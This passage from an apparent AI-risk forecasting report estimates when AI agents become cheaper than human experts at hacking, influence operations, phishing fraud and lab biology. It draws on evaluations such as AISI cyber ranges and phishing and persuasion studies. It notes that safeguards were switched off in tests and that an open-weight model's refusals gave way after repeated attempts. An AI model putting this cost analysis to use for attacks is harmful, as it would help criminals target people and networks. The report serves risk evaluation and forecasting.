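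The unaided baseline is useful for tracking AI progress because it stays the same while models improve. An attacker deciding whether to employ anyone needs the baseline for experts with AI tools, which changes with each new model. A forecast should give the date of its human data and state which tools the participants had. Even METR's baselines are mixed, because Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts that broke the rules against AI tools in one set of tasks but allowed such tools in another.

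Studies of "uplift" measure how much AI improves people's performance. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran such a study for hacking, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, and want regulators to require developers to report their models' uplift. Uplift results go out of date quickly because they apply only to the models the participants used.

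### METR's two spending curves

Agents and people may gain different amounts from a larger budget, which a single cost per success doesn't show. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) therefore compares the score that an agent reaches for each amount of money with the score that people reach, plotting each as a curve. The score could be the speed of a program, the number of flaws found or the probability of completing a task. Spending should include everything the work requires, such as computing for experiments as well as tokens or wages.

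The curves can be compared at an equal score or at an equal budget. METR defines the human-relative cost at a fixed score as the amount people need to spend to reach that score, divided by the amount the agent needs to spend. This is the inverse of the cost ratio used here, so a value above 1 means the agent is cheaper. The expenditure horizon is the largest equal budget at which the agent still matches or beats people.

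Suppose people find one flaw in a large program for every $1,000, however much they spend. An agent finds its first flaw for $250, but needs four times the money to find twice as many flaws.

| Budget | Flaws found by the agent | Flaws found by people |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 1 | 0.25 on average |
| $1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| $4,000 | 4 | 4 |
| $9,000 | 6 | 9 |
| $16,000 | 8 | 16 |

The expenditure horizon is $4,000. The human-relative cost, and therefore whether the agent is cheaper than people, depends on the number of flaws required. Finding two flaws costs $2,000 with people and $1,000 with the agent, so the human-relative cost is 2. Finding eight costs $8,000 with people and $16,000 with the agent, so it is 0.5.

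METR explains this pattern by comparing the work to picking apples. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it quickly collects the ones within reach and then makes little progress, so running it twice doesn't double the result. The penetration-testing study suggests hacking may follow a similar pattern. Professionals kept submitting flaws throughout their allotted time, while most agents declared themselves finished early, one of them in under 20 minutes.

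The best plan may be to use both the agent and people. In the example, the agent finds flaws more cheaply than people for the first $1,000, but beyond that people find more per extra dollar. A buyer with $4,000 could spend $1,000 on the agent and $3,000 on people and get five flaws, compared with four from either alone. This assumes that people are just as productive after the agent has found the easy flaws, and that they don't find the same ones.

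Even on a single task, comparing an agent and an expert at equal budgets can also favour a different one than comparing their cost per success. The earlier agent, at $100 per success, is cheaper than an expert who always succeeds for $300. But a buyer with one target and exactly $300 to spend can be certain of success only by hiring the expert.

METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Two leading contributors described the work behind six of their improvements, which took about 140 hours and produced a 9.8% gain. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other entries and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors' figures include time spent on ideas that failed, which a baseline built only from successful attempts would miss.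 They leave out much of the background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours in a year.

The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run over five days. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 or more. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a speed gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% and 50% of those gains, respectively, and the horizons are not adjusted for this. Newer models have since replaced both models.

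These horizons depend heavily on the human baseline. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A tenfold change in the human cost therefore changes the horizon 120-fold. METR warns that the horizon can be unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small change in the human curve's slope then moves the crossing point a long way. The human-relative cost at a fixed score changes only tenfold. It also remains usable if agents come to beat people at every budget, in which case the curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. The fixed-score comparison is therefore safer for dating a crossover on a stated task.

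## Cyber tasks where the comparison has been made

AI agents already cost less per success than human experts on most short hacking exercises, and very probably on whole simulated networks too. There is less evidence for more realistic targets, and even the most realistic studies did not include defenders trying to stop the attack.

Few of these studies timed any people, but a forecaster can still work out how fast an expert would have to be to match the agent's cost. If an expert costs $100 an hour, an agent that costs $10 per success is cheaper than any expert who needs more than six minutes per success. If no expert could plausibly work that fast, the agent is already cheaper, and the exact human time doesn't matter.

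### Web flaws and practice challenges

In the second half of 2025, Irregular and Wiz, a cloud security company, built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real security incident. An agent received the address of one site and had to exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine of the ten. Irregular reports a cost per success of under $1 for six of these and between $1 and $10 for the other three.

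Irregular compares these costs with bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for seven of the nine flaws. Each bounty is at least 500 times the agent's cost, but the comparison overstates the agent's advantage. The person who earned the bounty first had to find a site with a flaw, while the agents were told which site to attack and that it had one. When the testers instead told agents to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, the cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, and the agents missed some of the nine flaws.

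The cost of an expert's labour is a better comparison than a bounty, which also reflects the report's value to the company. An experienced penetration tester solved the challenges beforehand, but Irregular doesn't say how long that took. At $100 an hour, $1 buys 36 seconds of work, so the agents were almost certainly cheaper on the six cheapest challenges. The other three are less clear. One of the flaws was a folder left open to the internet, which Irregular calls a quick find for an experienced tester, but the agents missed it in some runs. An expert who found it in five minutes would cost about $8, which is within the agents' range of $1 to $10.

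Retrying seemed unlikely to fix some failures. The tenth challenge required the agent to look for leaked passwords in public code stored elsewhere, and no agent did this in any run. Irregular and Wiz also gave an agent a real incident to investigate. The agent took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing, while a human investigator searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. Irregular suspects that the agent fixated on the partial results it received at the start. Newer models may do better, but on this incident the human was cheaper per success at any token price, because the agent never succeeded.

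By July 2026, AI runs on practice challenges cost so little that the comparison hardly depended on how long humans took. In their Cybench study, Kassianik and colleagues capped spending at $2.10 per run for most models. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 of 117 runs for a total of $42.47, or about 39 cents per success. An expert paid $100 an hour would have to solve a challenge in 14 seconds to match that. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 76% of runs at about $1.06 per success.

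Some challenges may cost much more than the average, but the spending cap limits how much. If a model solved a challenge in only one of its three runs, that success cost at most $6.30, which pays for less than four minutes of expert time. These models are therefore already cheaper per success than human experts on practically every Cybench challenge they solved. GPT-5.5 failed seven runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classified all seven as refusals, so refusals may be its main remaining obstacle.

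Cybench is public, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. Kassianik and colleagues checked for this on another public test they used, in which the model investigates a past attack. GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points without access to the evidence. They did not run that check on Cybench, and an unfamiliar challenge of the same difficulty could cost more to solve.

AISI's private tasks are less open to this problem. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the cost per attempt equals the cost per success. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An expert paid $100 an hour would need to finish a task in about nine minutes to match Opus 4.6, the most expensive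 of the four. Tasks that both models always solve tend to be easy, though, so these costs don't apply to AISI's harder tasks.

### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* made the comparison on a large university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours looking for flaws. The researchers gave the same task to several agents, including some that ran on ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns parts of the work to other models, which can work in parallel. Another component checks whether a suspected flaw is reproducible before the agent reports it.

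The study's abstract gives nine valid flaws, an 82% rate of valid reports, and a cost of $18 an hour against $60 for a professional. Those results come from two versions of ARTEMIS. The one that found nine valid flaws used models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional. The cheaper version ran entirely on GPT-5 and cost $18.21 an hour. Both versions reported 11 flaws, but only six of those reported by the cheaper version were valid.

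The table converts these figures into a cost per valid flaw. The researchers recorded costs for 16 hours but scored only the first ten, so the calculation assumes a constant rate of spending. The last column adds $60 per report for a professional to spend an hour checking it.

| Who did the work | Cost of ten hours | Valid flaws | Cost per valid flaw | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 | $140 |
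| ARTEMIS with several models | $590 | 9 | $66 | $139 |
| Average professional, at a US salary | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | $149 |
| Average professional, at the study's flat fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 | $352 |

Hourly cost is misleading because it doesn't measure output. An $18-an-hour agent would cost the same per hour even if it found nothing. The version with several models cost almost as much per hour as a professional but about a quarter less per valid flaw, because it found more flaws than the average professional.

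The cost advantage per flaw depends on which costs are counted. If the full 16 hours of spending counts towards the flaws found in the first ten hours, the two versions cost $49 and $105 per valid flaw, compared with $87 for the salaried professional. Checking every report nearly eliminates the advantage of both versions at salary rates. A company that buys a security test has to pay for that check, but an attacker can try the flaw instead, at the risk of wasting time or alerting the target.

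The average also doesn't show the large differences between flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine, but ARTEMIS, which had trouble with the machine's graphical interface, found it only after the researchers gave it hints. On another machine, the professionals gave up because their browsers would not load an outdated page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line. Although the agent was cheaper per flaw on average, a buyer who wanted the Windows flaw still needed a person.

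Results on practice challenges poorly predicted results on the university network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench challenges, compared with 45.9% for a simpler scaffold, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 outscored half of the ten professionals, while the same model in the simpler scaffold scored below all of them. A forecaster who measures costs with one scaffold on short exercises could therefore badly misjudge the same model's cost on a network.

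This cost comparison is the closest to real conditions, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The ten-hour limit may also have favoured whoever found the easy flaws fastest, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

### The Last Ones

ARTEMIS and the professionals could report any flaw they found. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent has to complete a single 32-step attack, from exploring a simulated company's network of about 20 machines to taking it over. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody responds to alarms.

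*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026, none of which completed the range. The best run completed 22 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours AISI estimates a human expert would need. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It estimates the human time at 20 hours. Neither estimate accounts for experts who fail.

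Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, concluded that a human expert was still cheaper per success than Mythos Preview. A run with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, cost roughly $80. Bowley multiplied that by five for Mythos Preview's higher token price, then allowed for the extra tokens that the later, harder steps would need, and arrived at about $880 per run. At three successes in ten, that gives $2,900 to $3,500 per success. Fourteen hours of an expert's time, at $125 to $190 an hour, would cost $1,750 to $2,625.

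The $880 is probably about double what it should be. AISI limited every run to 100 million tokens, and its later comparison puts an Opus run of that length at about $85. Unless Mythos Preview's mix of input and output tokens was much more expensive than Opus's, its runs cost about five times that, or $425 each. That is about $1,420 per success, less than Bowley's lowest figure for the expert. If the expert needs 20 hours, the human cost rises to between $2,500 and $3,800.

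Three successes in ten attempts are too few to settle the question. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which puts the cost per success between $650 and $6,400. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 later attempts. At the same price and token limit, that gives about $710 per success, with a range of about $480 to $1,620. That whole range is below $1,750, so the crossover on The Last Ones had probably happened by then.

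AI may have become cheaper per success than the expert earlier, because the failures of older models don't rule it out. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs, at about $85 each, but its true success rate could still have been as high as 26%, which would make its cost per success about $330. To show with 95% confidence that Opus cost more per success than a $2,000 expert, AISI would have needed about 70 failures in a row, costing nearly $6,000.

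Opus was probably not that close, since its average run covered only half of the steps. But the problem is worse for cheaper models. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, so the model could succeed only once in 1,600 runs and still cost less than the expert. AISI's comparison used ten runs per model, which is too few to measure a success rate that low.

The crossover on The Last Ones also doesn't extend to every kind of network. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for attacks on industrial equipment. AISI notes that the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

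### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in all 12 runs, is much closer to a well-kept company network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate sections for office systems, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on the machines. AISI gave the models no passwords and told them only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

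GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. This only approximates the cost per success, because a few very expensive runs could have pushed the average above the median. The $50 figure in some headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs it completed, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours.

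Neither Zorz nor Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a human time for the range, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio from their accounts. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Some press coverage contrasted the model's five hours with those five months of human work, but they don't indicate how long a human attacker would need.

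The 20 hours estimated for an expert to complete The Last Ones gives a rough lower bound for Zero Energy, which AISI considers significantly harder, though it cannot say by how much. If an expert needs at least that long, the human cost at $100 an hour is at least $2,000, about twelve times GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. GPT-6.2 Astra would still be cheaper for an attacker who can hire skilled people at $20 an hour, since 20 hours of their work would cost $400. GPT-6 Astra, at $429, would cost slightly more than they would.

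The true human cost may be much higher, because many qualified penetration testers might fail at this task. Zorz reports that the models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools because AISI had planted no way in. AI is therefore very probably already cheaper per success than human experts on Zero Energy, although there is no human baseline.

The date of the crossover is harder to determine. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, so the crossover came by 13 November. GPT-6 Astra may have reached it earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

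Besides the absence of live defenders, several test conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real network:

- A fault in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. Thesis9 reports that AISI treats this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation.
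- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

All of these would have helped a human attacker too, so they lower the cost of an intrusion without necessarily changing which attacker is cheaper. A forecaster should adjust for them when estimating the cost of a break-in, but to estimate the cost ratio, the forecaster needs to ask whether they helped the models more than they would have helped a person. The foothold, for example, spared the models the work of getting in from outside, and nobody has measured whether models are as good at that as at moving around inside.

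The safeguards, which AISI had switched off, are different because they affect only the AI. OpenAI tightened them before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it continues to monitor. The $168 is therefore the cost for someone with that kind of access. For an ordinary buyer, the cost per success could be far higher, or infinite if the model always refuses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, refused all 117 of its Cybench runs in the study by Kassianik and colleagues.

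Open-weight models offer a way around safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal. However, the two strongest open-weight models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and neither completed even The Last Ones. For attackers who have to rely on open-weight models, AI may not yet be cheaper per success than human experts at attacking whole networks.

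### What remains unmeasured

The table compares the studies by how fast an expert at $100 an hour would have to work to match the agent.

| Task | AI cost per success | Expert time at the same cost | Actual human time | Has the crossover passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, GPT-5.5 | $0.39 | 14 seconds | Not measured in the study | Yes, for nearly all solved challenges |
| Web flaws, 2025 models | Up to $10 | Up to 6 minutes | Not published | Yes, for most |
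| Flaws in a university network, ARTEMIS | $30 to $66 | 18 to 39 minutes | 87 minutes on average | On average, before checking |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | $710 to $1,420 | 7 to 14 hours | 14 to 20 hours, estimated | Probably |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | About $168 | 1 hour 40 minutes | Unknown | Very probably |

None of these results covers a live target whose defenders try to stop the attack. The university network was live, but its staff let the attacks continue. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no human defenders.

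Defenders could change the cost ratio because agents may be worse at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 100% of tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. Irregular also reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the word evidently covers very different levels of defence.

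If an expert costs $2,000 per success and an agent costs $168 per attempt, the agent breaks even at a success rate of about 8%. Defenders could stop eleven of every twelve attempts and the agent would still cost about the same per success as the expert, provided failures cost the attacker nothing. Any failure cost would lower that share, but the same defenders would also catch some human experts, which would raise the expert's cost per success.

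RAND argues that tests now need active defenders because AI has become too capable for simpler settings. It warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. To estimate when AI becomes cheaper per success than human experts, a test would also have to put human attackers up against the same defenders and record how often the AI and the humans each get caught. Until someone runs such a test, forecasts for defended targets must assume detection rates for both.

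## Persuasion, fraud and biology

An agent in a hacking test can fail a hundred times and use up only tokens. In persuasion, fraud and laboratory work, nearly every attempt also uses up something else, such as a stranger's attention, a criminal's time or materials.

Let K be this extra cost per attempt. The attacker pays K on every attempt, unlike the failure cost L, which applies only to failures. The cost per success is then (C + K)/p, where C is the computing cost per attempt and p is the success rate. If C is $1, K is $99 and p is 10%, a success costs $1,000. Free tokens would lower that to $990, while doubling the success rate would lower it to $500.

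### Checking machine-written posts

Influence operations spread messages under false identities to shift public opinion. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) considers operations in which a person reviews each machine-written post before it goes out, and asks when this is cheaper than having people write the posts.

A writer who earns w an hour and produces n posts an hour costs w/n per post. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. These give an average cost of 44 cents per post. If a model generates each post at cost C, a share p of its posts is usable, and people review posts r times as fast as they write them, each usable post costs (w/(rn) + C)/p. This is the earlier formula for checked results, with a person checking every output.

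At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a person paid $5.47 an hour writes 15 posts an hour, at 36 cents each, and reviews machine-written posts six times as fast. Computing costs about 1 cent per post. If 75% of the machine's posts are usable, each usable post costs about 9 cents, including review. If 25% are usable, each costs 28 cents, and below about 19%, having people write everything would be cheaper. Across the full ranges, the average break-even point is 25% usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%.

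Wages barely affect the break-even point, because higher wages raise the cost of both writing and reviewing, but they do affect how much an operator saves. If 75% of posts are usable, Musser estimates an average saving of $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Labour already made up most of these costs in 2023. In the midpoint example, free tokens would cut the cost of a usable post only from 9.4 cents to 8.1, while removing the reviewer would cut it to just over 1 cent. Models have improved a lot since then, and most operators could probably now skip the review for short posts. If so, AI passed the crossover for writing such posts some time ago. But Musser's model covers only writing, and running the false accounts can cost more than writing their posts. A usable post also counts as a success in the model even if nobody reads it or changes their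 mind.

### The cost of persuading a voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost per persuaded voter. It treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter has to receive a message and then accept it.

Two survey experiments, with about 10,400 people in total, compared how well chatbots and human campaign messages persuade the people who receive them. In the first, participants either chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about an immigration policy or watched a three-minute video of a human advocate. Support for the policy initially rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and the chatbot was again no more persuasive than the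 human messages.

A conversation cost about 5 cents in computing. If it raises support by 5 points, one person in 20 changes their mind, so persuading someone who is already listening costs about $1.

Finding people willing to talk to a chatbot costs far more than the computing. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on social media advertisements and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Adding 5 cents for computing and dividing by the 5% persuasion rate gives $74 per persuaded voter, including $1 for computing. When they also offered people $1 to take part, the total fell to $53. Recruiting from a paid survey panel lowered it to $48.

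Chen and colleagues put the cost of ordinary campaign advertising at $100 per persuaded voter, which suggests that chatbots are already cheaper. But the comparison depends on how much of the effect measured in a survey remains in real life, where people are less attentive. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much would remain for video advertisements, and received a median answer of 14% and a lowest answer of 1%. They used the 1% for advertisements but assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect.

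Showing an advertisement once costs about 5 cents by their estimate, and its lasting effect in the survey was 5 points. The cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives, which gives $100 if 1% survives and about $7 at the experts' median. Advertisements are cheaper than the cheapest chatbot method if slightly more than 2% of their effect survives. They are also cheaper at 1% if campaigns pay $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, as Google's data suggest, instead of the $50 that practitioners reported. The cost per persuaded voter would then be about $5 to $16.

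Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbots' real-world effect. People who came to the chatbot through social media also engaged with it less than paid panel members did, so the $74 and $53 estimates are probably too low. The study therefore doesn't establish that chatbots have become cheaper than campaign advertising. It also measured survey answers, and a person who supports a policy in a survey may not vote accordingly.

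The low prices may also not hold for a large campaign. The survey panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win over only about 5,500 people. On social media, fewer than 1% of those who saw the paid offer had a conversation of at least two messages. *Tailored Truths* (2025) points out that lower costs also open up persuasion to small groups and local elections. A few hundred votes can decide a council seat, so the shortage of willing listeners matters less in such races.

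Newer models could lower the cost by being more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares more recent models directly with campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative. If conversations persuaded twice as many people, the $74 would fall to $37. Cheaper tokens can save at most $1 of the $74, so a forecaster should track how persuasive models are and what it costs to start a conversation.

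### From a click to a completed fraud

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could write these messages as well as experts. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of phishing email.

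Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link. Emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails both got 54% to click, and AI emails that a person had checked got 56%. With about 25 people per group, the true click rates for AI and experts could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that an automated email costs 5 cents plus one minute of a person's time, while an expert's email takes half an hour. At the average US wage they used, $34.55 an hour, each click costs about $1.16 with AI and $32 with an expert. At a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, the costs are about $0.26 and $5.

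The estimate of the expert's cost is probably too high for this experiment. Heiding and colleagues count half an hour of work for each recipient, but their experts wrote one email for the whole group. Spread over 25 people, half an hour comes to 69 cents each, which puts the cost of a click at about $1.30, almost the same as with AI. A shared email works only when the recipients have a lot in common, as these did, so AI's cost advantage is mainly in writing individual emails to many different people.

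Building the AI tool also took about 260 hours, which Heiding and colleagues price at $16,120. With half an hour of expert time per recipient, the tool recovers that cost after about 970 emails at US wages, or about 6,200 at Russian wages. Today's coding agents would probably make such a tool much cheaper to build.

A criminal profits from a click only if the victim then hands over something valuable, the criminal uses it before anyone notices, and the payment gets past the bank. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payoff, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, which had a median of 2.35% and industry averages from 0.6% to 7.9%. The table applies those rates to the costs per click at US wages, with half an hour of expert time per recipient.

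| Share of clicks that pay off | Cost per fraud, AI | Cost per fraud, expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $194 | $5,300 |
| 2.35% | $50 | $1,360 |
| 7.9% | $15 | $400 |

Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136, so the AI's emails make money at the middle and high rates but not at the low one.

These figures leave out the work that follows a click, as Heiding and colleagues note. If each click takes someone ten minutes to follow up at the same US wage, each fraud costs $245 more at the middle rate. The total becomes about $295 with AI and $1,600 with an expert, so AI is about five times cheaper instead of 27 times. Fraud using AI would also lose money, since each fraud brings in only $136. An agent that could also do the follow-up would restore most of AI's advantage, but a study of clicks can't show whether an agent could do it.

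Better emails can't lower these costs much further, because even if every recipient clicked, the cost per click would fall by less than half from its level at a 54% click rate. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) evaluates personalized pretexts in AI-written phishing, but to estimate the cost per completed fraud, a forecaster needs to know how many clicks lead to a loss, how many hours criminals spend on each one and how many payments banks stop or recover. Researchers can't ethically carry out a whole fraud on unsuspecting people, so this information would have to come from banks, victims and records seized from criminals.

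### Laboratory work

A biology project depends on materials, equipment and manual skill as well as knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in reconstructing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off.

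Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two smaller laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants, and neither found a clear benefit.

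Tokens were a tiny part of the cost in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, which would cost at most $56 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million. Participants attended an average of about 148 hours of sessions, worth $2,960 at an assumed $20 an hour. The AI group had four successes, which works out to about 2,850 hours, or $57,000 of labour, per success. With so few successes, the true figure could be anywhere from about $23,000 to $210,000.

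That is only part of what the work would cost outside the trial. The organizers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, but that is the cost of running an experiment and does not indicate what an attacker would spend. The trial also compared novices with other novices, so it measured how much AI helps novices, not whether AI is cheaper than an expert.

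AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), biologists, most of them with doctorates, earned $200 for each such task they finished without AI, with a limit of five hours. If the experts' answers were always right, an agent costing $2 per attempt would be cheaper per success at any success rate above 1%. AI is therefore probably already cheaper than experts on many of these tasks, at least where the model doesn't refuse.

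But a good answer on a computer is only a step towards a laboratory result, as a click is towards a fraud. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with an AI model's help. Reflection cautions that the trial did not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work.

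### Why cheaper tokens barely change the total

In this invented example, physical costs far exceed the cost of advice. Each attempt at a laboratory project requires $40,000 for materials, equipment and space, and $20,000 for hands-on labour. Advice costs $5,000 from an expert or $100 from an AI model.

| | Expert advice | AI advice | AI advice, tokens 90% cheaper | AI advice, success rate doubled |
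|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical costs and labour | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Advice | $5,000 | $100 | $10 | $100 |
| Success rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Cost per success | $650,000 | $601,000 | $600,100 | $300,500 |

The AI's advice costs a fiftieth as much as the expert's but lowers the cost per success by less than 8%. Cutting token prices by a further 90% would save $900 per success. If the AI's advice were slightly worse and the success rate fell from 10% to 9%, each success would cost about $668,000, more than with the expert. Reusing equipment after a failed attempt would lower these totals, but labour and materials would still cost far more than tokens.

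Better advice could matter much more than cheaper advice, because it raises the success rate. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined one task from the trial by Hong and colleagues. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 used a correct approach, and 12 of those succeeded. Wrong advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 had used a correct approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right approach may also have been better at laboratory work.

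Biologists disagree about how much protection a lack of hands-on skill provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, warn against relying on it. But forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 27% success for the AI group, against the actual 5.2%. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to show 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A rise from 5.2% to 11% would roughly halve the labour cost per success, which lower token prices could not do.

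Slow feedback also limits retries, because a laboratory attempt may take weeks. If each attempt takes two months and succeeds 10% of the time, a 95% chance of success requires 29 attempts, or nearly five years if they run one after another. Running them in parallel would take more space, staff and materials. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where a test is slow and expensive and often gives only a partial answer.

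When each test is expensive, choosing the next one well matters a great deal, and agents are still weak at it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35, a difference that matters little if a poor choice wastes a month of laboratory work.

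None of these studies gives a reliable cost per success for biological misuse, so forecasters can't yet predict when AI would become cheaper than human experts at it. To estimate that cost safely, researchers would need a harmless project that covers the whole process, including buying materials and setting up the laboratory. They would compare novices using AI with trained biologists working without it, and record the hours, materials, equipment and computing each group used, including what was used by people who gave up.

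## Projecting how fast the cost of a fixed task falls

Tokens make up most of the cost of an attempt in a hacking test, so a forecaster who knows today's cost per success also needs to know how fast that cost is falling. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things.

An annual rate is easier to picture as a halving time. If a cost falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every 12 × log 2 / log r months. A cost that falls fivefold each year halves about every 5.2 months, and one that falls tenfold halves about every 3.6 months.

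### Token price, fixed-task cost and frontier cost

People who say that AI is getting cheaper may mean the token price, which is what a provider charges per token for a particular model, or the fixed-task cost, which is the lowest cost of completing a fixed task with any available model. The frontier cost, which is the cost of running the newest models on the hardest tasks they can do, has been rising.

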